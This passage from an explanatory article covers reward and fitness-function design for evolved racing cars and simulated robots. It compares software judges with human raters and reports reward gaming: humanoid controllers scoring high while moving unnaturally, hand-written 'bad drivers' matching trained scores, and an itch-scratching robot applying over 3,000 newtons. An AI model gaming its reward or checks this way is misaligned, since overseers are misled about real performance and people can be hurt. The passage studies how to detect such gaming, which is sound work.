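The last method differed from the first only in who commented on the winner, once in each of four rounds, so a very small amount of human review accounted for a large difference in rule-breaking. The software judge did better at choosing between agents. It agreed with people on 74 per cent of pairs, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (79 per cent). With video alone, its agreement fell to 63 per cent.

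The system also discarded reward functions that agreed poorly with past preferences before training, much as Muslimani and colleagues suggest. This filter needed about 100 preferences to predict the later results clearly better than chance, and none of the runs collected that many.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* looked for gaming among simulated robots rather than cars. It compared six published systems, including the automatic version of REvolve, which did best on three of the four sets of tasks. Two of the researchers then watched the robots. Of 67 trained controllers for a humanoid robot, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and both researchers judged that all nine moved unnaturally. To find out whether the training or the benchmark was at fault, the researchers ran the bad-driver test on the benchmark, which was already in use. They wrote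 two bad controllers by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained ones.

Other recent work evolves the driving program itself or a similar control program. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) uses a language model to write and revise control programs, and *EvoSignal* (2026) does the same for programs that control traffic lights. The programs in *Code Evolution for Control* earned less reward on average than neural networks but were easier to read and more reliable on safety measures. The paper's main results do not include how often the programs gamed the fitness function. Loopholes should be easier to find in readable code if someone reviews it.

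The usefulness of automatic comparison also depends on when it is done. *RHyVE* (2026) treats each generated reward as a hypothesis and argues that comparing rewards is informative only at certain levels of the learner's skill. The same probably applies to fitness functions. If all the cars still crash in the first bend after five generations, the results can't show which function would produce the better racer.

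### What raters can and cannot see

When people choose which cars survive, their approval becomes the proxy for good driving, and strengths or faults they don't notice have no effect on selection. Suppose one car is fast but crashes once every ten minutes on average, while another is slower but never crashes. A 35-second clip of the fast car shows a crash only about 6 per cent of the time. If raters prefer the faster car whenever they see no crash, it wins about 94 per cent of the comparisons.

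The humanoid and assistance robots provide some evidence that human raters can miss important details. Ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple handling tasks, but at only 0.36 for robots that help patients and 0.26 for the humanoids. Much of what counted for these robots, such as contact force or exact speed, is hard to judge from video. One robot that scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

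Hazra and colleagues used new raters for the final comparison, which guards against the quirks of the first group but not against errors that most people share. Showing raters the crash count, the speed and the worst clip from a long trial would help more. So would a strict limit on crashes that applies no matter how much raters like a car.

Human review is still worth doing because people can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that a software judge had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and that some task descriptions were wrong. The judge had flagged neither problem. At Essex, the wall between the car and the checkpoint was evident from the drawing of the car's path but not from the checkpoint count.

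Reviewers are most useful where the measures disagree. A designer with 100 cars and an hour to review them could watch the top scorers first, then the cars that raters like but that crash often in long trials, and then those that score well on the training track but badly elsewhere. The designer can add any car that uses a new trick to the set of bad drivers, so that the next version of the fitness function has to rank it below the beginner.
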